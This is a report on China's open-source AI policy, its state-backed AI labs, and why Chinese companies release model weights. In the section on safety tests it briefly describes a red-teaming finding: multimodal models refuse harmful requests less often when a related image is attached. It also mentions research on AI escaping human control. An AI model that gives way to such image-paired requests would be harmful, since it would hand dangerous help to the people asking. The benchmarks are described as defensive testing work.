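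The government still encourages Chinese developers to use foreign platforms, where they can draw on others' work and gain influence. For now, domestic platforms are mainly a backup in case developers lose access to the foreign ones. They also give the authorities more control, because regulators can penalise a Chinese host that fails to verify its users' identities or to remove problematic models promptly.

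### Did Beijing design this, or did local governments compete?

The measures are similar enough to suggest central direction. Beijing's and Shanghai's open-source plans made the news within a day of each other in December 2025, four months after the AI Plus Opinions, and Shanghai officials wrote that their plan carried out national arrangements for open source. On a visit in April 2025, Xi Jinping urged Shanghai to take the lead in AI and set an example for other regions. Ministries have backed two AI pilot zones in the city. The central government may also share the cost, since Shanghai's measures and the Beijing sub-centre's draft both promise to recommend applicants for national vouchers.

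Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argues that the push for AI plans came mainly from local governments. Ten provincial-level governments published 11 AI plans in 2015, and seven published nine more in 2016. Altogether, 14 had issued AI plans before the State Council issued its own in 2017. All 14 then issued new plans, many of which continued or modified the old ones. Zeng calls this putting "old wine in a new bottle" to win central support. Local officials also had their own reason to act, because they were responsible for economic growth in their areas and competed for the same companies, investors and engineers.

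This chronology has weaknesses. Central agencies published a three-year AI plan in May 2016, so some of that year's local plans may have followed it. The count also depends on what qualifies as AI; one of Zeng's examples is Guangdong's February 2016 plan for intelligent manufacturing. But the 11 plans from 2015 came before either central AI plan, so they are hard to explain as responses to an order from Beijing.

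It is harder to tell from the dates whether local support for open source led or followed national policy. Ningbo's Spark Plan, Zhejiang's talent criteria and Shanghai's awards all came before the State Council issued the AI Plus Opinions in August 2025. But national plans had endorsed open source since 2017, and DeepSeek's success in January 2025 gave every local government a new reason to support it.

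Wenzhou's officials cite Zhejiang's provincial programme as the basis for their measures, but they seem to have borrowed some of the details from Shanghai, which is outside the province. Wenzhou issued its terms a month after Shanghai, and its clause on model vouchers describes eligible uses in nearly identical words. The Beijing sub-centre's draft has the same heading for its voucher clause as Shanghai's measures. Wenzhou and Shanghai could both have used an earlier template. Their rates differ, however, with Wenzhou paying up to 30 percent of a model contract and Shanghai up to 50 percent.

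Cheng and Lim (2025) argue in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* that the central government sets the goals and local governments have flexibility in carrying them out. This middle position fits the evidence better than either account alone. Central approval helps explain why so many places use the same language, and rivalry helps explain why they offer companies such similar benefits. Xiamen, a port in Fujian Province, issued its own AI measures in April 2025, with grants of up to 10 million yuan for winners of certain national research competitions.

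### What rivalry gains and costs

Competition lets many places try different approaches. Zeng describes how the central government can adopt local policies that work, while local officials bear the cost and blame for those that fail. Wuxi, a city in Jiangsu Province, tried to attract Chinese entrepreneurs back from abroad, and other cities copied the idea before it became national policy. Cities in Zhejiang have partly specialised. China Daily's *Zhejiang cities accelerate AI development with tailored strategies* (2025) reports that Ningbo is concentrating on manufacturing, Wenzhou on digital security and Taizhou on robotics.

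Companies may value these efforts for reasons other than subsidies. Infinigence AI had seven employees when it moved into a government-backed cluster in Shanghai and more than 200 two years later. Its chief executive, Xia Lixue, told Fan, in *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence*, that being close to computing power, suppliers and engineers had helped more than individual subsidies. This is one successful founder's view, and the cluster was also a public project. Subsidies may also only offset a location's disadvantages. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, told AI News that strong funding was one of Shanghai's main advantages but operating costs there were high.

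Rivalry between local governments leads to duplication. Zeng added up the targets that 11 provincial-level governments had set for their core AI industries in 2020 and got 344 billion yuan, more than twice the national target of 150 billion. One estimate put the industry's actual size in 2019 at 57 billion. Generous subsidies also attract companies that only pretend to work on AI. Zeng cites a Deloitte report that put their share at "90% or even 99%", which seems to be an expression of alarm rather than a measurement.

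Provinces and cities are also duplicating computing centres, at greater expense. In a draft of its 2025 economic policy, Zhejiang planned five computing clusters with 10,000 AI chips each. Jinhua, a smaller city in the province, wants a centre of that size by 2027, and Taizhou is expanding another. Jinhua's officials plan to connect theirs to a provincial network that can send it work from elsewhere, which should reduce waste. Local demand is uncertain because companies in Hangzhou earned over 70 percent of the profits in Zhejiang's AI industry in 2024. In Xinhuanet's *Zhejiang Forges New Competitive Advantages with Digital and Intelligent Technologies* (2025), Chen Zhiran, who directs an AI research centre at the province's planning institute, called for careful planning to avoid "redundant, low-quality construction".

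Open-source communities cost less to set up than computing centres, but they are harder to duplicate successfully because developers want to join communities that other developers already use. Shanghai and Zhejiang each want one or two communities with global influence by 2027. Shanghai also planned to launch an international platform in 2026, and Beijing wants companies and open-source organisations to build platforms for hosting and developing open models. These communities and platforms would compete for developers with Hugging Face and with ModelScope, which already has more than 20 million users.

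## What the state-backed regional labs have built and released

China's state-backed regional labs trained some of the country's first large language models. They still publish new ones, but private companies now make the stronger chat models. The labs' most widely used releases are text-search models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which developers download tens of millions of times a month. The labs also share computing time, help write standards and test other developers' models. Some of their researchers have gone on to run companies.

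### Founders, staff and money

| Lab | Founded | Main backers | Known for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang Lab, Hangzhou | 2017 | Zhejiang Province, Zhejiang University, Alibaba | Scientific computing |
| Peng Cheng Lab, Shenzhen | 2018 | Guangdong Province, Shenzhen | Shared computing, PengCheng Mind |
| BAAI, Beijing | 2018 | Beijing, science ministry | Wudao, BGE search models, FlagOS |
| Shanghai AI Lab | 2020 | Shanghai | Intern models, standards, safety tests |
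| Beijing Institute for General AI (BIGAI) | 2020 | Beijing, science and education ministries | Research on general intelligent agents |

Shanghai AI Lab, like Peng Cheng Lab, is a new R&D institute and so has a duty to work with industry. BAAI is a non-profit whose founding members include companies, universities and research institutes, according to *BAAI*, a page in LangChain's documentation for programmers.

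The labs' closeness to industry is clearest in who runs them. Shanghai AI Lab's director until late 2023 was Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of the computer-vision company SenseTime. Zhou Bowen, who took over in 2024, had been chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and head of AI research at the online retailer JD.com. Wang Jian of Zhejiang Lab came from Alibaba. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of government-linked institutions that work on AI safety, also found people with ties to both Shanghai AI Lab and SenseTime, but did not try to measure the overlap.

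Reliable budget figures are scarce. Shanghai's maximum grant for new AI research institutes gives some idea of what a rich city will pay, but not of the existing lab's budget. Some unofficial Chinese sources describe Peng Cheng Lab and Shanghai AI Lab as national laboratories. If they are right, the central government probably pays part of the labs' costs as well.

BIGAI and Zhejiang Lab have contributed the least to open-weight language models. The computer-vision scientist Song-Chun Zhu founded BIGAI after returning from the University of California, Los Angeles (Johnson, 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*). The institute works with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its task is basic research on agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, and it could succeed at that without publishing a competitive chat model. Zhejiang Lab has concentrated on computing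 for science, and its GeoGPT geoscience models are built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

### Peng Cheng Lab: computing as a utility

Peng Cheng Lab's most ambitious project is China Computing Net (C2NET), which it leads with Huawei. MERICS describes it as a grid that links AI computing centres, data-centre clusters and supercomputers, so that users can buy capacity regardless of where the machines are. The lab's director, Gao Wen, compares this to buying electricity. C2NET is part of a larger national network that the National Development and Reform Commission launched in 2021, alongside a plan to move more data processing to western China, where land and power are cheaper.

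The case for pooling computing power became stronger after the American chip controls. Developers had to use a mixture of chips, and by March 2023 more than 30 cities were building or planning their own AI computing centres. C2NET combines different types of chip and is meant to use them more fully. A university in a city with no spare capacity could send its work to a centre that has some.

Pooling has technical limits because the chips training a single large model have to exchange results constantly. Distant centres are therefore better at sharing out many separate jobs than at working together on a very large one. However, Peng Cheng Lab and Baidu developed a technique for training a model collaboratively in the cloud, which can reduce the computing required. The political obstacles may be just as large. Ministries, local governments and companies all started similar schemes, and MERICS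 warned in 2024 that infighting among them could lead to fragmented and wasteful investment.

C2NET was supplying computing power to at least some developers by early 2026. It was one of several sponsors of a Lunar New Year event on OpenI, the open-source community that Peng Cheng Lab hosts, according to OpenI (2026). From 14 February to 3 March, registered developers could use several hundred high-performance chips without using computing credits, though they might have to queue at busy times. One task was to reproduce published research papers in MindSpore, Huawei's software for building AI models. Several hundred chips are useful to students and small research groups, but they are a small fraction of what Zhejiang plans for a single computing cluster.

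Peng Cheng Lab contributed more directly to leading models in 2021, when it provided the computing power for PanGu-α, an early Huawei language model, and for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which *Chinese AISI Counterparts* ranks among the most advanced Chinese models of that year. Huawei trained PanGu-α on its own Ascend 910 chips, which gave the company early experience of using them for a large language model. The survey could not establish whether the lab had provided computing power for advanced models since then.

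Peng Cheng Lab has also released its own open language model, PengCheng Mind. It runs on Huawei's MindSpore, while most developers use American software such as PyTorch. Having a working model built on domestic software offers some protection if the United States restricts access to open-source software. The lab also gives Huawei another user for MindSpore, even if few people download the model.

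The lab also has military ties. It is one of China's main cyber ranges, where people practise attacking and defending computer systems in simulated environments, and it formally collaborates with the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* therefore considers the lab a less suitable partner for foreign safety institutes, even though Gao has written at length about the danger of losing control of AI.

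### BAAI: from Wudao to the software underneath

BAAI opened in November 2018 and launched Wudao 1 in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Jiang (2024), in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools*, calls Wudao 1 China's first large language model. According to Leiphone's *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026), the academy had published over 200 open models by June 2026, and by its own count they had been downloaded more than a billion times.

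BAAI's research has since moved away from chat models. Emu3, which it released in 2024, handles text, images and video the way language models handle text, by splitting them into small units called tokens and learning to predict the next one. *Nature* published the work in January 2026. In June the academy presented Physis-v0.1, an early version of a "world model" meant to predict how a physical scene will change, along with models for brain data and drug discovery. These are long-term research projects, and their results will be hard to compare with a company's chatbot.

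BAAI also makes FlagOS, a common software layer for running AI models on chips from different makers. China has many competing chipmakers, and software written for one company's chip often runs badly or not at all on another's. Running ten models on 32 types of chip might take 320 separate adaptations. With a common layer, developers adapt each model and each chip once, for a total of 42. FlagOS 2.1 supports 32 chips from 18 makers. BAAI reports about 375,000 downloads and 56,000 developers reached, so FlagOS still has a much smaller audience than the academy's models.

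Of the labs' releases, the BGE family of models has the largest audience. BGE's embedding models turn a passage of text into a list of numbers (1,024 for BGE-M3), and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A company can convert its documents in advance, convert a customer's question when it arrives and retrieve the documents whose numbers are closest. A chat model can then answer from those documents. BGE also includes rerankers, which sort the retrieved passages by relevance to the question.

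These models do not generate text, so they rarely appear in reports on competition between chatbots. They are small and cheap to run. The smallest of the popular ones has 33.4 million parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

### Shanghai AI Lab: models for science

Of the five labs, Shanghai AI Lab has stayed closest to what private developers do. Its Intern family includes general language models and the InternVL models, which also work with images. *Intern-S1* (2025) explains the lab's turn towards science by arguing that open models had come close to closed ones in popular fields but were still far behind in demanding scientific work, where researchers often depended on specialised models.

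The lab released a much larger successor, Intern-S1-Pro, on 4 February 2026. It has one trillion parameters, and the lab calls it the largest open scientific model, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). It activates only eight of its 512 component networks, or about 22 billion parameters, at a time, which reduces the cost of running it.

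Anyone may use and modify Intern-S1-Pro under the Apache 2.0 licence. But the European Open Source AI Index's *Intern-S1* found no information about the sources of the model's training data, so it is open-weight but not strictly open source. Although the lab is publicly funded, it is no more open about its data than the leading companies are.

In May 2026 the lab made *Intern-S2-Preview* by further training Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on scientific material. The new model has only 35 billion parameters, yet the lab compares it favourably with the trillion-parameter model on several core scientific tasks. Starting from a company's open weights saved the public institute much of the cost of training. This reverses the usual picture, in which public labs do the expensive groundwork and companies build on it.

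### Standards and safety tests

In July 2023, a group chaired by Shanghai AI Lab began work on national standards for large language models. Its members included Huawei, the security company Qihoo 360 and the speech-technology company iFlytek. MERICS traces this arrangement to the 2017 "national team" policy, under which officials pick leading companies to develop particular fields of AI and set standards for them. The lab sells less than these companies do, which may have made it an acceptable chair for a group of competitors.

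Standards of this kind can determine what developers have to describe and how they measure it. BAAI has contributed to two standards on large models, one on general requirements and one on evaluation. Lin Yonghua, one of its vice presidents, also chairs an international working group on evaluating language models. A lab can do this work without having the best model, but it needs staff who understand how such models work.

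Shanghai AI Lab's safety research consists largely of tests. MM-SafetyBench, first published in November 2023, covers 13 kinds of harmful use and tests models that accept both text and images. It is built on a weakness the researchers found, which is that the models refused unsafe requests less often when a related picture was included, such as a picture of a bomb with a question about making one. SALAD-Bench, from June 2024, covers six broad areas of risk, including help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It can also compare methods of attacking a model's safeguards with methods of defending them.

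Other developers can check their models on the lab's OpenCompass platform, which mostly ranks models by ability but also includes six safety tests. BAAI runs a similar platform, FlagEval. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found that OpenCompass's GitHub repository had over ten times as many stars as FlagEval's. Users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, but they can use a tool without starring it, so stars are a crude measure of use.

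A good score on such a platform may also mean different things in different countries. Under "safety and values", FlagEval checks whether a model helps with cyberattacks, reveals private information or "maliciously slanders the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). When the survey appeared, FlagEval had no test for whether a model could escape human control, although BAAI's leaders had spoken publicly about extreme risks. Huang Tiejun, then BAAI's dean, and Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Lab had co-written a detailed 2021 paper on how a very capable AI might escape human control.

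The authorities have given this work some official standing. In July 2024 Shanghai AI Lab and the city announced a joint AI safety and governance laboratory. In February 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI joined other institutions in forming the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the association mainly represents China abroad and showed few signs of testing models itself. Several members run tests, but the quality of those tests is sometimes unclear. By June 2025 the association had not yet produced substantive domestic safety policy, particularly on rigorous testing of the most advanced Chinese models.

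### How much people use the labs' releases

In early May 2026, BAAI's *BGE* page on Hugging Face showed the following downloads, which cover roughly the previous month:

| Model | Type | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | Embedding | 22.6 million |
| bge-m3 | Embedding | 16.9 million |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | Embedding | 11.5 million |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | Reranker | 7.7 million |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | Embedding | 6.9 million |

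Together, these five old search models from one publicly funded institute had about 65.5 million downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives February 2026 totals of 153.6 million for Alibaba's Qwen language models and 71.2 million for those of eight other leading developers combined.

Lambert and Brand leave out embedding models because they want to track models that generate text. They add that small, specialised models can dominate download figures while doing little to advance the technology. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) includes embedding models but counts only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. All five BGE models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so their recent downloads would not count.

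The cut-off makes sense because automated software often downloads the same old model repeatedly, sometimes just to check that a program still works. The BGE figures probably include many such downloads, and one active company could account for thousands. The figures show that programmers have built the models into a lot of software, but they don't measure how many people benefit.

Other evidence confirms that some of the use is real. NVIDIA's *bge-m3* page offers the model in the American chipmaker's catalogue under the permissive MIT licence. LangChain, a common toolkit for building AI applications, has a ready-made component for BGE. Users of the marketplace OpenRouter were sending the model about 10.2 billion tokens a week in June 2026, at one cent per million tokens, according to OpenRouter's *bge-m3* page. That comes to only about $102 a week, so the model could be very useful to other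 people without ever supporting a business for its developer.

BGE also helps explain BAAI's claim of a billion downloads. At 65.5 million a month, these five models alone would reach that number in a little over 15 months, so search models probably make up most of the total. In June 2024 Jiang also made a misleading comparison between more than 47 million downloads of BAAI's models and 1.2 million of Meta's Llama 3. BAAI had been releasing models for years, while Llama 3 was about two months old.

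Shanghai AI Lab's download figures are far lower. In June 2026 its *Intern Large Models* page listed 56,700 recent downloads for one version of InternVL3.5, 20,000 for a second and 10,400 for the largest. The lab is still the only one of the five labs among the 13 Chinese developers that Lambert and Brand track. No Chinese state lab is among the ten most-downloaded developers that Longpre and colleagues list, either for the period since 2020 or for models created in the year to August 2025.

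A scientific model with few users may still be valuable if those users make discoveries with it, which download counts don't measure. BAAI reports that its model for brain data helped scientists with a study of memory and sleep published in *Science*.

### From the labs to companies

Researchers have taken knowledge from BAAI to private developers. The academy's Wudao project gave them experience in 2021 of training models at a scale that few Chinese organisations had attempted. Jiang reports that several Wudao researchers now lead prominent AI start-ups. One of them is Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led Wudao and co-founded Zhipu. BAAI also says it has incubated companies working on large models and robotics.

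In a more recent example, the city is paying companies to adopt a lab's software, FlagOS. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *2026年度“中央引导地方”及“新一代信息通信技术创新”专项众智FlagOS加速计划方向拟立项课题公示清单* lists projects that the commission plans to support. ModelBest, a private developer, is first on the list and is to adapt its small open MiniCPM models to FlagOS and make them run faster. An AI subsidiary of China Telecom is to work on Chinese chips, and several robotics companies are to use a version of FlagOS made for robots.

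If ModelBest succeeds, people who download MiniCPM may be able to run it on more Chinese chips, which would be a direct effect of a public lab on a private developer's open-weight model. The list is weaker evidence that companies want FlagOS for its own sake, because the city helps fund the institute that makes the software and would now also give companies grants for using it. The number of companies that keep using FlagOS after the grants end will be better evidence.

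Companies have also influenced the labs. Shanghai AI Lab's directors came from industry, and its newest science model is built on Qwen. BGE-M3 is adapted from XLM-RoBERTa, a text model that researchers at Facebook, now Meta, released in 2019. Like other developers, the labs have saved money by building on openly released models.

### Leaders or supporters?

MERICS's *Profile* of Shanghai AI Lab, published after the first meeting of national AI safety institutes in November 2024, argues that state-backed labs in China are "frontrunners in advanced AI development" and increasingly in governance, while big technology companies drive AI development in the United States. The labs can attract excellent researchers and have good equipment.

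This description was reasonable in 2021, when BAAI launched Wudao and Huawei and Baidu trained models on Peng Cheng Lab's machines. It was harder to defend by late 2024, when Alibaba's Qwen had become a standard starting point for derivative models. DeepSeek released R1 a few weeks later. The description has remained more accurate for governance, because Shanghai AI Lab leads a standards group that includes much larger companies.

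*China's AI Landscape* (Qian) instead finds that private companies have dominated both the development and the deployment of models since 2023. It draws on more than 6,000 records of AI services and algorithms filed with Chinese regulators up to November 2025. State-owned companies, universities and public labs have become more active but remain secondary. Shanghai AI Lab is one of the few public institutions building general-purpose models. More public institutions build specialised models, such as Tongji University's civil-engineering model.

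The filings probably understate what the labs do. Developers must file models that they offer to the public as a service in China, and a research model that people only download may never become one. The registry also usually lists a whole family of models once, so it cannot show which organisation improves its models fastest. The December 2025 chatbot ranking does not have these gaps, but it supports the same conclusion because its leading Chinese models all came from private developers.

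The largest open model also appears to come from outside the state-backed labs. When Shanghai AI Lab released its trillion-parameter model in February 2026, it claimed a size record only among scientific models. That November, People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) described Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the largest open model in the world. As the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily had good reason to celebrate a state lab if one had held the record. Parameter counts indicate who can afford the largest training runs, though a larger model is not necessarily better.

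The second view is therefore closer to the truth for language models since 2023. The labs still matter because they do work that companies have little reason to do, such as writing software for 18 rival chipmakers and giving computing time to students. Some of their later releases also remain important. Programmers still rely on BAAI's search models, which came out in 2023 and 2024, when the companies were already pulling ahead in chat.

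None of these histories shows what would have happened without the labs. Tang Jie already had a post at Tsinghua and might have trained a large model there, perhaps later or on fewer chips. Huawei made its own processors and could probably have trained PanGu elsewhere. If BAAI had never released BGE, many programmers would have used a different embedding model, and the loss would have been the difference in quality.

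Comparing cities with and without a lab would not settle the matter either. All five labs are in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou, which had money, universities and technology companies before the labs opened. Qian found that five provincial-level regions account for over 80 percent of the models in the registry, and the labs are in four of those regions. A researcher would learn more by using employment records to track the labs' staff into companies, or from C2NET's logs, which could be used to check whether any developer trained a published model on the shared machines.

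## Why companies release their weights, and who pays for them

Companies released their weights for different reasons, and most funded their models with private money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for its early models from a hedge-fund fortune and released them before the government noticed the company. Alibaba can give models away because it sells the cloud computing that runs them. Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Baidu kept their best models closed until DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and ByteDance still keeps its best models closed. State investors bought shares in DeepSeek in 2026, long after it began releasing its weights, so their investment does not explain that decision.

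### DeepSeek before its breakthrough

Liang made his money at High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade. In an interview for DarkWaves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said that many of the fund's original staff had worked on AI and had tried several fields before succeeding in finance. They now wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities, and would leave applications until later. ChatGPT influenced the decision. Liang has said he began hiring language-model researchers only after it became popular, according to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a newsletter writer's account of visits to about ten companies in 2026.

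Accounts differ on who funded DeepSeek. Sacra, a company-research site, lists High-Flyer as DeepSeek's only source of funds before 2026, while The Information reports that the company relied entirely on Liang's personal wealth. Either way, the money was private. The state helped indirectly by funding the universities and research that trained the engineers DeepSeek hired.

Liang's stated reasons for openness in those years had little to do with sales. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes a 2024 interview in which Liang argued that a closed model protects a company from competitors only temporarily. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". In the translation Fortune (2025) published, he added that giving back "attracts talent".

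In January 2025, the month after DeepSeek released V3, Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a high-level government symposium. Meinhardt and colleagues describe this as the company's first major political acknowledgement and cite reports that some of its executives later faced travel restrictions. Lingua Sinica's writer, who tests how Chinese models handle political subjects, thinks DeepSeek's answers have moved closer to the Party's positions since the leadership endorsed it. DeepSeek had been publishing weights since at least May 2024, so official recognition did not prompt its openness, though it may have changed its models' answers.

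Liang was still turning investors away in March 2025. He was reportedly reluctant to take money that might end free, open models (Nover, *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*).

### The two funding rounds of 2026

DeepSeek decided to raise outside money in the spring of 2026. The Information reported that it did so because Mythos, a powerful closed model from the American company Anthropic, had alarmed it. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) said in May that the company's first outside investment had come from the Chinese government. There was also speculation that the state's semiconductor fund would lead the round, but the South China Morning Post reported that Liang turned out to be the largest investor.

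The round closed in June 2026 at more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). A Chinese article translated by Sinocism (2026) lists the main contributions:

| Investor | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5 |
| NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital | 3 each |
| National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | 1 |

The terms gave Liang more control than even his own contribution would suggest. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership he manages instead of into DeepSeek. They received no votes and cannot sell for five years, according to Emirates 24/7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*. That article is a Reuters story based on a report in The Information, which Reuters had not been able to verify. EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50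 Billion* adds that investors get confidential financial information and preferential access to future rounds in return.

The national AI fund, one of the central government's main vehicles for investing in the field, was the only exception. It invested directly, received voting rights and may sell at any time. These terms are more notable than the amount. The fund's one billion yuan was about 2 percent of the money raised. Sacra derives a value for the whole company of about 351 billion yuan from a regulatory filing, and at that value the fund's stake would be less than 0.3 percent. That is too small to outvote Liang, but the fund has the standing of a shareholder, which Tencent did not get even though it invested ten times as much.

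A second round began within weeks. DeepSeek wanted at least 10 billion yuan more, but in July it told prospective backers that it was suspending the deal, partly because Liang was angry that his remarks to investors had leaked (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). By late October the target had grown to about 100 billion yuan, mainly for computing power, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), which cited a Shanghai newspaper. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* puts the final amount at nearly $16 billion and says the investors include some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Sacra cites a valuation of $90 billion. If both figures are right, the new investors together own between 15 and 18 percent of the company. The state's influence depends on how much of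 that stake it holds and what voting rights come with it.

The national AI fund bought its shares in DeepSeek about 17 months after the company released R1 under the MIT licence, so the investment cannot have caused that decision, though it might affect later ones. Fan and Li report that Liang promised investors in at least one meeting to keep developing open models, but he made the promise while raising money and it does not bind the company.

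State money is also so common in Chinese technology that it is weak evidence about any one company. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). A start-up that raises a lot of money in China will probably have a state shareholder whether or not it publishes its weights.

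### What the other companies did

| Company | Main business or backers | Best models before R1 | Best models since R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang and his hedge fund | Open | Open |
| Alibaba | Online retail, cloud computing | Mostly open | Mostly open; Qwen3.7 held back |
| Moonshot AI | Alibaba, Tencent and others | Closed | Open from July 2025 |
| Zhipu | Alibaba, Tencent, state entities | Closed | Open from July 2025 |
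| Baidu | Search engine | Closed | Some open from June 2025 |
| ByteDance | Consumer apps | Closed | Closed |

In a March 2024 interview, when Moonshot's Kimi models were closed, the company's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that closed models would win because they attract the most talent and capital. He said a company with a leading model "would very likely be irrational" to release it, and that opening up was for companies that had fallen behind. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025. When an interviewer asked a month later whether this was a belief or a market manoeuvre, Yang said it was a mixture of the two.

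Zhipu released the weights of small models in 2024, including a series for phones and other devices. It began releasing its flagship's weights with GLM-4.5 in July 2025, after R1 had changed its leaders' minds. Tiezhen Wang, who used to run Hugging Face's work in the Asia-Pacific region, told AI Proem that Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team use openness to win attention and recruit staff. Open weights also help Zhipu meet its particular need for trust abroad, because a foreign bank that distrusts Chinese servers can still run GLM on its own.

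Baidu changed its position the most. Its chief executive had been among China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 the company released the weights of Ernie 4.5. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute this to competitive pressure from permissively licensed models.

Alibaba was releasing Qwen models long before R1, and it decides model by model whether to release the weights. In 2026 it withheld the weights of Qwen3.7 but released those of Qwen3.8. Its customers can therefore rely on a steady supply of open Qwen models, though the best Qwen model may not always be open.

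ByteDance publishes some of its models but has kept its Doubao models closed. Doubao is China's most popular chatbot, with 345 million monthly users according to Lingua Sinica. According to the leaked transcript of the investor meeting, Liang asked of ByteDance's closed model, "what benefit does it have?" The benefit may be that no other company can offer those users the same product.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

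Liang's fullest explanation comes from that transcript, which circulated in July 2026. Bloomberg has not verified it, and The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy that translated part of it, warns that the speaker has not confirmed the recording. According to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, state-owned Yicai nevertheless reported its main points, including that openness and earning money are compatible. The versions contain errors. In one passage Liang seems to call withholding the weights a concession, which makes no sense given his other remarks. In *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, Wu (2026) suspects a transcription error.

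Even if the transcript is accurate, it records what Liang wanted investors to believe. He told them that DeepSeek had to support itself because "the government won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* advises against taking this literally and says he was probably assuring investors that he would manage the company's finances soundly. In the 2024 interview, he presented openness as a matter of culture and respect. In 2026, he told an audience that included investors that openness had no effect on the business model. These statements could both be true, but each also suited the audience he was addressing.

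Lab visits have a similar problem. Lingua Sinica cautions that the hosts were trying hard to make a good impression, and a Chinese newspaper covering the trip quoted someone who called it a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad. Most researchers gave practical reasons for releasing weights. A Moonshot employee, for example, said that without open source "no-one knows who we are". Policy and communications staff tended to echo official language about helping developing countries. The researchers' explanation is more believable because it is less flattering, but they may not make the decisions.

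What companies did is better evidence than what they said about it, so each explanation has to account for the pattern in the table.

### Testing the explanations

Three of the four closed developers released their weights within about six months of R1, a strong free model, which suggests that they were reacting to rivals' releases. Once users can download a good model for free, a weaker closed one is hard to sell, and its developer loses little by giving it away. ByteDance could keep its models closed because its users come for the app. Alibaba was also under pressure. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, said that the AI team cancelled its holidays and slept at the office until it had shipped a competitive model. But rivalry cannot explain why DeepSeek and Alibaba originally opened their models.

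Reputation and recruitment better explain why DeepSeek releases its weights. A company without a famous product can attract engineers by publishing work that shows its ability and letting them put their names on it. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* found that Chinese labs care a lot about how outsiders view their open releases; several responded directly when the newsletter ranked them. However, Moonshot and Zhipu kept their best models closed in 2024, when they also needed a reputation. Recognition probably became a reason to release weights only after R1 showed how much attention an open model could attract.

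Cloud sales explain well why Alibaba releases its weights, but they do not account for the choices of some other companies. Tsai has said that open models create demand for AI and therefore for the computing that Alibaba rents out. He contrasts companies like his with "pure-play model developers", which have trouble making money from open models. Yet DeepSeek and Moonshot are pure-play developers and publish their flagship models, while ByteDance and Baidu had cloud businesses and kept their flagships closed in 2024.

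Distrust of Chinese services abroad should matter most to companies that want foreign business customers. This is consistent with the behavior of Zhipu and Moonshot, and with that of ByteDance, whose Doubao app serves people in China. Lingua Sinica's source hoped that American companies such as Apple and Walmart might notice and adopt Chinese models. But the benefit of openness may vary by region. Most of the 24 people the newsletter's writer interviewed in Southeast Asia's technology sector welcomed cheap AI but did not think it mattered whether a model was open, because they saw China and the United States as two powers making systems their own countries did not control.

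A more mechanical explanation is that a lab may have enough chips to train a model but too few to serve everyone who wants to use it, so it publishes the weights and lets others run the model. Training needs a fixed stock of chips for a few weeks or months, while serving takes more chips with every new user. If this explanation were right, companies with few chips would be open and those with many would be closed. Kotasthane and colleagues reject it because Alibaba has China's largest cloud and releases the most models, while smaller start-ups often tried to charge for access first. They overstate the case when they call the pattern "the exact opposite" of the prediction, because DeepSeek, which has far less computing power than the internet giants, is open and ByteDance is closed, as the theory would predict. But Alibaba does not fit the theory, and neither did Moonshot and Zhipu before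 2025.

Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese developer 01.AI, attributes openness to a more general weakness. "They cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share," Lee said of Chinese companies, comparing them to a study group whose members learn from each other's releases. By this reasoning, a Chinese company that caught up with the Americans would start closing its models. Yang made much the same prediction in 2024. Alibaba's decision to hold back Qwen3.7 might be an early sign of this, but Moonshot later released Kimi K3, its strongest model at the time.

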